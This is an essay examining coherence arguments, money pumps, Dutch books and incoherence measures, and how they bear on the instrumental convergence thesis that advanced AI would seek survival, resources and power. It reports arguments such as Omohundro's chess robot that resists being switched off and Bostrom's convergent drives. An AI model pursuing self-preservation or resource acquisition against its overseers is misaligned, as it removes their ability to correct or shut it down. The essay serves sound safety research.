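# Measuring how coherent AI agents are, and what partial coherence means for instrumental convergence

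## Coherence, exploitation and the argument that AI would seek power

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices ought to fit together. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a language model that can browse the web and run code. The theory requires only that an agent be consistent, or coherent, and leaves open what it should want. An agent's beliefs are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, and its choices are coherent when they maximise some utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. Since the late 2000s, researchers who worry about advanced AI have used this standard to argue that capable AI systems would become coherent and would therefore seek resources, power and their own survival.

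### Credences, preferences and utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and the probability axioms then require a credence of 0.5 in no rain. A preference is a comparison: an agent prefers A to B when it takes A to be the more desirable of the two. A utility is a number that records where an outcome stands in the agent's preferences. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability p:

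EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to show where such numbers could come from. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The ranking alone does not show whether they like Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they find the two offers equally good. If that chance is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. A scale from 1 to 5, which would put Bangkok at 4, would work equally well because only the relative distances between the options carry information.

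In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a set of preferences fits on such a scale if and only if it satisfies four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
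- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

An agent ranks gambles as an expected utility maximiser would if and only if it satisfies all four axioms. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent does not need to store a utility function or think about one, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences.

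### How incoherence can cost an agent

The usual argument for why a person or machine should satisfy the axioms is that violating them can cost money. Suppose an agent has intransitive preferences, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units. A trader offers it C for A and 1 unit, then B for C and 1 unit, then A for B and 1 unit. The agent accepts each trade because it prefers what it is offered, and it ends up with A again but only 7 units.

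This is a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a corrupt dean who sells a job candidate three contracts in rotation at 20 dollars a swap, until the candidate has spent 60 dollars and holds the first contract again. Gustafsson adds that the agent must know the whole series of offers in advance, since otherwise the loss might come from ignorance and not from its preferences. An agent that looks ahead can escape this version of the pump, though Gustafsson constructs others that it cannot.

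The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities and together lose money whatever happens:

An agent with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if a coin lands heads and 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails. It has spent 1.30 and exactly one ticket pays out 1, so it loses 0.30 however the coin lands.

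The coin example comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which also gives a less obvious one. Someone gives event Q a probability of 0.6, gives R a probability of 0.7 if Q happens, and gives "Q and R" a probability of 0.2. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the first two imply that "Q and R" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which contradicts the third. Suppose a winning ticket on any of these bets pays 1 dollar. A trader sells this person ten tickets on Q at 0.60 dollars each and ten tickets on R at 0.70 dollars each, refunding the R tickets if Q doesn't happen. The trader also buys ten tickets on "Q and R" from the person at 0.20 dollars each. Whatever happens, the trader makes at least 1 dollar overall.

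Violating independence also exposes an agent to a money pump, which Yudkowsky builds from an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that the gamble goes ahead only if the person wins a coin toss, so independence requires the same choice in both. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the toss to switch to the riskier gamble and, if they win the toss, another penny to switch back.

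### From coherence to power

The step from these puzzles to AI goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own values it has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal, including chess.

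Incoherent preferences can leave a system open to exploitation, which Omohundro defines as losing resources without any compensating benefit by the system's own values. This can happen without an adversary. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Markets and natural selection gradually remove such weaknesses, but only those that competitors are currently exploiting. A self-improving AI could go further by inspecting its own structure for every possible vulnerability. Omohundro expected it to remove its irrationalities as long as doing so was "not too expensive", with the rational agent of economics as the limit of this process. The condition about expense matters because it allows an AI to remain partly incoherent.

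Yudkowsky's essay develops the middle of the argument at greater length. Its central concept is the dominated strategy, which does worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky contends that many separate mathematical results support the same conclusion, that an agent which avoids dominated strategies must look as if it had probabilities and a utility function. The essay's final claim is weaker than its title suggests. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and claims that a powerful machine which does not visibly hurt itself will look at least approximately coherent to human observers. Yudkowsky also concedes in a footnote that the essay's demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs of one.

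The standard statement of the final part is older than that essay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named it the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise the chance of realising an agent's goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

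- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, because the present goal fares better if the future agent still has it;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions;
- technological perfection, because better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values;
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computation can serve almost any project.

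Two later critics have stated the steps of the argument more precisely than its proponents did. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, presents the first half as two premises and a conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis into a claim about what would help an agent and a claim about what the agent will do. Combining the two accounts, and treating power as one of the convergent means, gives an argument with five steps.

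1. An agent whose credences or preferences violate the axioms is exploitable: some series of bets or trades, each acceptable to it, leaves it worse off by its own lights.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not remain exploitable, because competition, their designers or their own self-improvement will remove the weakness.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will behave as expected utility maximisers.
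4. For most utility functions, survival, resources and power raise expected utility.
5. So sufficiently advanced agents will tend to pursue survival, resources and power.

Thornley denies step 1 for completeness. Step 2 is a prediction about how real systems change, and the existence of a money pump is not enough to support it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021, mainly by Katja Grace) lists further conditions: the agent must be able to detect the flaw, stand to lose enough to make repair a priority, respond to that loss by becoming coherent, and have the means to change its own preferences. Early arguments for step 4 relied on plausible examples. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called these arguments "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* and offered a formal model, and other researchers have since tried to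 prove theorems about the step.

Step 5 looks like a formality and is not one. Thorstad points out that money would help with many goals of Thorstad's own, yet it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught. Agents have several goals at once and may refuse to sacrifice the others. Many arguments for step 5, Thorstad notes, assume that the agent is well described as optimising a goal, often in the sense of maximising expected utility. That is where step 3 does its work. (The claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity is stronger again, and needs its own argument.)

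Bostrom's version, however, does not need the first three steps. In Bostrom's view, Dutch books give an agent no strong general reason to remove every incoherence from its beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by having some contradictory credences and saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom's version instead requires the agent to be intelligent, in the sense of "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". So there are two ways to reach step 5. Evidence that AI systems are incoherent counts directly against the argument from exploitation, but it counts against Bostrom's only to the extent that the incoherence also impairs the agent's planning.

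The separation is not complete, because some of Bostrom's more dramatic claims do depend on maximisation. In one of the paper's footnotes, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then go on acquiring resources indefinitely to keep rechecking that there are 32. This requires an agent that acts on any gain in expected utility, however tiny, when it has no better use of its time. An agent that maximised less exactly would probably stop after a few counts.

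### Five ways to fall short

An agent is partially coherent if it violates the axioms to a measurable degree. But "incoherent" covers several kinds of failure, and an agent may have one without the others.

Contradictory probabilities are failures of belief. The coin with credences of 0.6 and 0.7 is the simplest example, and the Q-and-R example is probably closer to what happens when someone asks a system related questions one at a time. Thornley observes that Dutch book arguments constrain only credences. An agent could have fully coherent probabilities and still have cyclic preferences.

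Cyclic choices need not be stupid. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, and cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three. But the drinker can tell one lump from three and prefers the sweeter cup. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

Missing preferences are harder to detect, because an agent that has to choose will choose something. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. This person's preferences are incomplete, because completeness requires either a preference or indifference between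 the two options. An experiment that records only forced choices could easily mistake a missing preference for indifference.

Preferences can also change with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a buyer who compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty. Each comparison makes sense, but together they may form a cycle. The philosopher John Broome replies that if the context changes what the buyer gets, the description of the option should include the context, and if it does not, the ranking should not change. Anyone measuring coherence therefore has to decide which options count as the same. If every rewording of a question creates a new option, no pattern of answers is inconsistent, and, as AI Impacts notes, any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks that history highest.

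Finally, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The axioms describe one fixed set of preferences and do not account for this variation. If a model chooses A over B in seven runs out of ten, it might have a weak preference that noise sometimes overrides, it might be indifferent, or it might have a gap in its preferences. The variation also need not be reliably exploitable, since a trader cannot count on the next answer.

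These failings bear on different steps. Step 1 concerns stable cycles and stable contradictions in probabilities, and an agent that notices one could in principle repair it. A gap in preferences blocks step 3 even if nobody can profit from it. Context effects and variation between runs raise a more basic doubt about whether the system has one set of goals for step 5 to apply to.

One open question is empirical. It is whether these shortfalls can be measured in actual AI systems, in units that are comparable across systems, and whether a system that scores well on one kind also scores well on the others. Another is theoretical, and concerns how coherent a system must be for the argument to apply. Omohundro described a limit that self-improving systems would approach, and current systems are some way from it. If step 5 holds only near that limit, their inconsistency is somewhat reassuring.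 But if ordinary competence at planning is enough, a system could give contradictory odds on a coin toss and still act to prevent its own shutdown.

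## What money-pump arguments show about agents that are not ideal

The argument from exploitation starts from the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can end up giving away something it values for nothing. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviewed the results that writers on AI cite for this claim and found that none establishes it.

Most of these theorems are representation theorems, which give the conditions under which a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. Examples are Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Leonard Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Neither involves trades, losses or adversaries, so neither shows what happens to an agent that fails the conditions. The complete class theorem comes closer, because it shows that a policy for acting on observations escapes domination only if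 it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent needs them.

Each money-pump argument depends on assumptions about how an agent chooses when it faces a series of offers. These assumptions matter more for some kinds of incoherence than for others.

### Cycles

The case against cyclic preferences is fairly strong. The Upfront Money Pump in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* works even on an agent with perfect foresight. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds A and knows it will get up to three offers, each made only if it refuses the one before. The first is to pay a small fee to keep A and end the game, an outcome called A-minus. The second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C.

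The agent reasons backwards from the third offer, where it would take C because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A-minus and B. The fee is small enough that the agent still prefers A-minus to B, so it pays. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers, but it knows that it would not refuse the third.

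### Missing preferences

Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for them in 1997, and Gustafsson later took it up. In the case of the person choosing between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, A is the egg with an extra dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is the album. They prefer A to A-minus but have no preference between B and either of them. They start with A. A trader offers B for A, and they may accept, since they don't prefer A to B. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and again they may accept. They now have the egg without the dollar, even though they knew about both offers in advance.

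But these preferences don't force the person to make either trade. Thornley proposes never choosing an option that you strictly disprefer to one you turned down earlier. A person who has given up A would then refuse A-minus and keep the album. This isn't a sacrifice, because they don't prefer A-minus to the album.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because the agent strictly prefers A to X. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it also strictly prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, it strictly prefers A to Y as well, so both remaining options are worse than A, and an agent with foresight would have kept A. The agent with cyclic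 preferences can't avoid the problem this way, because to keep A it would have to refuse C at the last step, and it prefers C.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences, those arguments do not bind it either. (The pump against cycles survives, because it needs only the strict preferences in the cycle and a small enough fee.)

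Gustafsson would not accept Thornley's rule. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Someone who holds the album and can swap it for the egg has the same two options however they got the album, so it should make no difference that they once had the egg and a dollar. A forum post titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this amounts to assuming an agent with no memory. That is slightly unfair, because under the principle an agent can remember its past, but the past should not affect its choice. The dispute matters less for predicting AI than for defining rationality, because a designer can build a system that consults a record of what it has turned down, whether or not an ideally rational agent would do so.

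Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a different gap in the argument, which concerns the continuity axiom. An agent can violate this axiom by refusing to accept even a tiny chance of some terrible outcome in return for a modest improvement. Such an agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of that outcome, and the same to remove a 0.01% risk. It gets something for its penny each time, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, even though its choices look odd. Gustafsson also offers only an approximate money pump for continuity.

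Bales suspects, however, that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system behaves rather than how it actually decides. Bales does not develop the point, but one argument for it is that a single observation of an agent following Thornley's rule would show it ending up with either the egg and dollar or the album, and either choice fits some complete ranking. An observer could detect the gap in its preferences only by watching many choices.

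### What the critics conceded

In the comments on Thornley's essay, Yudkowsky replied that completeness is easy to supply, because when an agent cannot compare two goods, a trader will swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a pump, and the agent, having no preference, will not object. But an agent that followed Thornley's rule would object to a swap that completed the pump. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also commented that the essay made too much of the word "theorem", since an informal statement of any theorem leaves out some of its assumptions. Shah agreed that coherence theorems alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous. He thought that one must argue separately that an AI system will have goals, and that there are plausible arguments that it will.

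Thornley also conceded that an attempt to build the most powerful agent possible might well produce something close to an expected utility maximiser. In the essay, Thornley disputed the narrower claim that an agent that starts out as something else will become one to avoid exploitation.

Thornley also came to doubt the assumption that agents foresee later offers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Offered A or C, it may take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but has two pennies fewer than if it had taken A at the start. An agent that knows about the later offers will take A immediately, but real AI systems often won't know about them. Thornley granted that this may be a reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences after all.

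### Passing up a gain

An agent can also do badly by missing an improvement. People who otherwise agree about money pumps disagree about this possibility. Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that incomplete preferences are harmless. An agent that always keeps whichever of two pizzas it already has behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Such a committee never pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started. Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market, which is hard to exploit but has no single utility function, because its behaviour depends on how past trading has divided wealth among the traders.

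Four years later, Wentworth changed position in *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023). It describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change it only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

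A contract would help them both. John agrees to allow the first trade with some probability, and David agrees to allow the second with some other probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Once the contract settles which vetoes they give up, the pair can act on a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like this in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, by precommitment or by modifying itself. They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses, including that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

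Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the problem comes from the veto, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. A better rule, which Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, is to reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every one of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent can choose freely among the remaining sequences. If an agent following this rule noticed that it could reach pepperoni through anchovy, it would not settle for mushroom. If it failed to notice, it would never learn what it had missed and so would have no reason to change.

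Wentworth answered that real agents are usually somewhere in between, planning ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley then proposed that the agent treat an uncertain future as a lottery and compare it with what it has now. This led to a disagreement that the thread did not settle. Suppose someone can be an accountant for certain, or can take a gamble that offers a small chance of the same job with one dollar more in pay and otherwise makes them a musician, a career they cannot compare with accountancy. However the gamble turns out, they will not prefer the original accountancy job to the result, and they may get something better. One commenter concluded that turning down the gamble is a mistake. Thornley disagreed, because the person will most likely become a musician and can reasonably have no preference for that over accountancy. Thornley also argued that the commenter's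 principle, applied generally, leads to cyclic preferences.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) studies a rule similar to Thornley's, under which the agent picks any acceptable plan that no other acceptable plan previously dominated. Petersen proves that such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, including in a broad class of cases where it is uncertain about the future. The paper also examines whether the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences, so that after enough choices it acts as if they were complete. This doesn't happen if no new options appear, even for an agent unaware of what choices lie ahead. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how far this process can go. Petersen gives the example of a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we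 can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay.

These results undercut the claim that an agent must complete its preferences to avoid waste, but they do not show that the gaps in its preferences will last. Thornley, who proposes in *The shutdown problem* to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems willing to shut down, admits that an agent seems to have no reason to protect its gaps. Filling a gap with a preference never leads the agent to make a choice it now disprefers. Its preferences therefore favor neither keeping the gaps nor closing them, and slight outside pressure, such as training that rewards decisive answers, might be enough to close them.

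### When every agent counts as coherent

Shah's more general objection is that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to its doing exactly what it does at each moment, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else. Grace (2021) restates this objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before answering it, and notes that Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agrees with Shah.

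Any money pump can be explained away like this, because an agent that pays to go round a cycle of trades may want the trades themselves. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. Coherence therefore constrains an agent's behaviour only once we have specified what counts as an outcome. If all we know about an AI system is that it maximises the expectation of some utility function, we can't tell whether it will seek resources or resist shutdown.

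Gustafsson also faces this problem, because an agent could escape the Upfront Money Pump by ranking "A-minus when I could have kept A" below B. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. That may be enough for a theory of rationality, which can take a view on what it makes sense to care about. Someone testing an AI system has no such theory of what the system may care about, so they must choose a list of outcomes, such as sums of money or numbers of lives saved, and defend that choice.

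Any agent can count as coherent if outcomes are described finely enough, but a description that is too coarse can make a genuine preference look like a contradiction. In Grace's example, a buyer trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. This looks inconsistent to anyone who ignores the day, but the buyer may value red balls more on Tuesdays. Researchers should therefore decide how to describe outcomes before they see any choices, and check whether their result holds under other reasonable descriptions.

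Measuring coherence also requires a test that an incoherent agent would probably fail. If an agent chooses once between each pair of three options, there are eight possible patterns of choices and only two are cycles, so a machine that picks at random would look coherent three times out of four.

### Whether incoherence gives an agent a reason to change

Grace thinks Shah's objection proves less than it seems to. It shows that coherence rules out no behaviour, but a tendency towards coherence could still make some behaviour much more likely. And an agent whose behaviour fits some utility function may still be incoherent, given the preferences and beliefs it really has. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. The first couple are happy to sit there. The second are stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside,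 but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

A hypothetical AI assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for a worse membership than the one that cost 5. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, but weighs these two aims differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change its policy. It may have no such reason if it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

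Grace calls this a force for coherence. The agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it, or more coherent competitors might displace it. Grace guesses that under this force, a buyer who is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It's unlikely to come to prefer some intricate sequence of purchases, let alone twitching. An agent that stops working against itself will also push harder in whatever direction it was already going. If Grace is right, greater coherence usually brings more of the behaviour that people see as goal-directed, including accumulating resources.

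The first route has a puzzle in it, which Grace has raised but not solved: does an incoherent agent have any more reason to become coherent than to become less so? Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and 1 dollar, and also, inconsistently, between an apple and 2 dollars. It can swap one apple for 2 dollars and then swap the 2 dollars for two apples. It is indifferent to each trade and would be equally happy to make them in reverse. Its attitudes therefore imply that one apple is as good as two and, by repetition, that any number of apples is as good as any other. If it also values a loaf of bread at 2 dollars, then bread is caught up in the same confusion. When a trader leaves this agent with one apple where it had two, it has lost nothing by its own exchange rates. It could as well conclude that it should become less coherent. (Philosophers have offered separate reasons for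 making credences less incoherent, but this puzzle concerns preferences.)

Grace's impression is that people become more coherent over time, perhaps because some attitudes govern how they revise others. The gym assistant prefers more money to less, and if that preference governs how it revises its other preferences, it will move towards coherence. But this assumes that the agent works that way. An agent could instead keep its exchange rates and learn not to mind the losses.

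The puzzle does not affect the other two routes. A developer who sees the assistant overpaying can decide that something is wrong without relying on the assistant's preferences, and a competitor that wastes less money will tend to do better whatever the wasteful agent prefers. The argument that agents are pushed toward coherence is therefore more secure when the pressure comes from outside the agent.

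### When repair costs more than it saves

Grace leaves open how strong the force is, saying that it depends on how much an agent would have to give up to reform. Humans are some evidence that the force can be weak, since they still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years. But Grace warns against reading too much into this, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took humans just as long.

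A rough calculation helps. Suppose an agent expects n encounters that trigger one of its inconsistencies. In each of them it goes round the cycle k times before it notices and stops, and it loses an amount L each time round. If removing the inconsistency costs C, then removing it pays only if

n × k × L > C

The agent that paid 1 unit for each swap lost 3 units per cycle. If it notices and stops after two cycles, each encounter costs it 6 units. If repairing its preferences costs 100 units, the agent does better to stay incoherent over ten encounters, because it loses only 60 units in total. Repair is well worth it over a thousand encounters, which would cost the agent 6,000 units.

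Bostrom thinks an agent can tolerate some contradictory credences because n may be small when exploiters are rare. But ordinary circumstances can trigger an inconsistency without any exploiter, as with Omohundro's driver, who circles between three cities. Grace gives the example of a company that wastes a great deal of effort because it goes through three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it cuts everything outside its core business.

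Noticing the cycle reduces k, and it also lets an agent refuse the next trade, which is easier than repairing its preferences. The agent is then hard to exploit without being an expected utility maximiser, so avoiding exploitation does not by itself lead to maximisation. This protection depends on memory, however. A language model that starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones could accept the same bad series of trades each time, and a trader could repeat it with thousands of copies. But a developer would pay for the repair only once and every copy would benefit, so the case for repairing a widely used AI system is stronger than the case for repairing one person with the same flaw.

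The cost C includes the work of finding the flaw, which may be spread across many preferences that each look sensible, and any damage the repair does elsewhere. For example, reversing a preference between two options to break one cycle can create another cycle that involves an option outside the first.

Bales considers the premise that advanced AI will not be exploitable, because developers will work hard to make it competent and exploitability undermines competence. This premise ignores these costs. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales rejects it and denies two further claims, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. The calculation above gives one reason to doubt the premise, which is that developers working on competence mainly fix flaws that cause someone a loss. A developer would soon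 fix an assistant that overpaid for gym memberships, but would have little reason to look for cycles in its preferences among outcomes that no user will ever ask it to trade. A system developed this way could become quite coherent about money and its everyday tasks but stay incoherent about almost everything else.

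## Measures of incoherent probabilities

Whether an agent benefits from repairing an inconsistency depends partly on how much it loses from that inconsistency each time. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out how to calculate this loss for contradictory credences, and the result can also serve as a score for how incoherent the credences are. There are several such scores, and they don't always rank two agents in the same order.

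### From a yes-or-no test to degrees

The probability axioms require that no credence is negative, that a proposition certain to be true has a credence of 1, and that when A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B. The statistician Bruno de Finetti connected these axioms to betting. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) restate his criterion that an agent has incoherent credences if and only if someone could make a Dutch book against it.

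An agent's credences in a proposition A and in not-A can be plotted as a point, with one credence on each axis. The correct answer is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the coherent credences are the points on the straight line between these two corners. With more propositions there are more corners, and the coherent credences fill the solid shape between them. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) calls this shape a polytope. If an agent's credences lie outside it, a flat surface can separate them from it, and the tilt of that surface gives the number of tickets a trader should buy or sell on each proposition to make a sure profit.

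De Finetti's criterion counts an agent with credences of 0.51 in both A and not-A as incoherent, just like an agent with 0.99 in both. That is too crude for people or machines, which will rarely be perfectly coherent. Epistemologists such as Foley and Plantinga argued that appealing to ideal rationality makes the probability axioms either irrelevant to real thinkers or an implausible standard for them. In *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, Zynda (1996) replied that an unattainable ideal still matters if we can tell which approximations to it are better. A machinist with a lathe never produces a perfect cylinder, but can still judge parts by how close they come to the specification.

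Zynda compared agents by which parts of their credences are coherent. For example, someone whose credences are coherent about the weather but not about sport does better than someone who contradicts themselves about both. The philosopher Julia Staffel objected in 2015 that this approach ignores the size of a contradiction. In the cases of 0.51 and 0.99, the same parts are coherent (each credence on its own, but not the pair), so the approach gives no reason to rank one agent above the other. Zynda had noticed the problem and thought that numerical closeness to a probability function was a separate sense of coherence, also worth developing. A comparison of AI systems needs this second sense, since nearly every system will contradict itself somewhere.

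### The rate of guaranteed loss

Schervish and colleagues measure incoherence as the agent's guaranteed loss from a Dutch book divided by the size of the bets. They divide by the size of the bets because doubling every bet doubles the loss without changing the agent's credences.

Suppose that an agent has credences q₁ to qₙ in n propositions. A trader sells the agent s₁ tickets on the first proposition, s₂ on the second and so on, where a negative number means that the trader buys tickets instead. A ticket on a proposition costs as much as the agent's credence in it and pays 1 if it is true. Let Iᵢ(w) be 1 if proposition i is true in a possible outcome w, and 0 if it is false. Then the trader's profit is

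profit(w) = s₁ × (q₁ − I₁(w)) + … + sₙ × (qₙ − Iₙ(w))

The trader's guaranteed profit is the lowest value of profit(w) over all possible outcomes. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio of guaranteed profit to bet size that the trader can achieve by choosing the numbers of tickets.

The size of a bet can be defined in more than one way. If a ticket costs 0.60, the agent can lose 0.60 and the trader can lose 0.40. Schervish and colleagues call these amounts the two parties' escrows, because each party might have to set that much aside to show that it can pay. They also consider a neutral measure, the number of tickets. For ordinary bets, this equals the sum of the two escrows, here 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.

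The agent's and trader's escrows give strange results in extreme cases. An agent that pays 1 cent for a dollar ticket on something impossible loses everything it put up, and so does an agent that pays 99 cents. Both have a rate of 1 relative to the agent's escrow, whereas their neutral rates are 0.01 and 0.99. If an agent is certain of both A and not-A, the trader risks nothing by selling it tickets on both. De Bona and Finger (2014) point out in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* that the measure based on the trader's escrow then becomes infinite. Schervish and colleagues thought the neutral measure probably had better mathematical properties, though they kept using all three.

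Most Dutch books involve several bets, so a measure of incoherence has to combine their sizes. Schervish and colleagues list conditions that a reasonable method should satisfy and find that the two extreme methods are adding up the sizes and taking only the largest. An agent with credences of 0.6 in both an event and its complement has a neutral rate of 0.1 by the first method and 0.2 by the second.

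The same approach works for people who never state a probability. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, a statistician who tests every hypothesis at the 5% level, regardless of how informative the data are, has to decide whether an unknown quantity is 0 or 1. When the data have a standard deviation of 1, preferring the 5% test to a 10% test amounts to buying a bet that the quantity is 0 for about 0.722. When the standard deviation is 2, preferring the 5% test to a 1% test amounts to selling that bet for about 0.698. The statistician therefore loses about 0.024 on each pair of bets. So an observer could in principle measure how incoherent an agent's beliefs are from its decisions alone, if they know what the agent is trying to achieve.

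### From betting loss to distance

Two versions of the neutral measure matter most for what follows. An agent's arbitrage profit is the largest guaranteed gain that a trader can make when the stakes on all the propositions add up to at most 1. Finding it is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

maximise t
subject to profit(w) ≥ t for every possible outcome w
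and |s₁| + … + |sₙ| ≤ 1

If we replace the last line with the limit |sᵢ| ≤ 1 for each proposition, we get what can be called the total betting loss. This is the same as dividing the loss by the largest bet.

Suppose an agent has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. The trader sells it x tickets on A and y tickets on not-A, and makes

0.5y − 0.4x if A is true
0.6x − 0.5y if A is false

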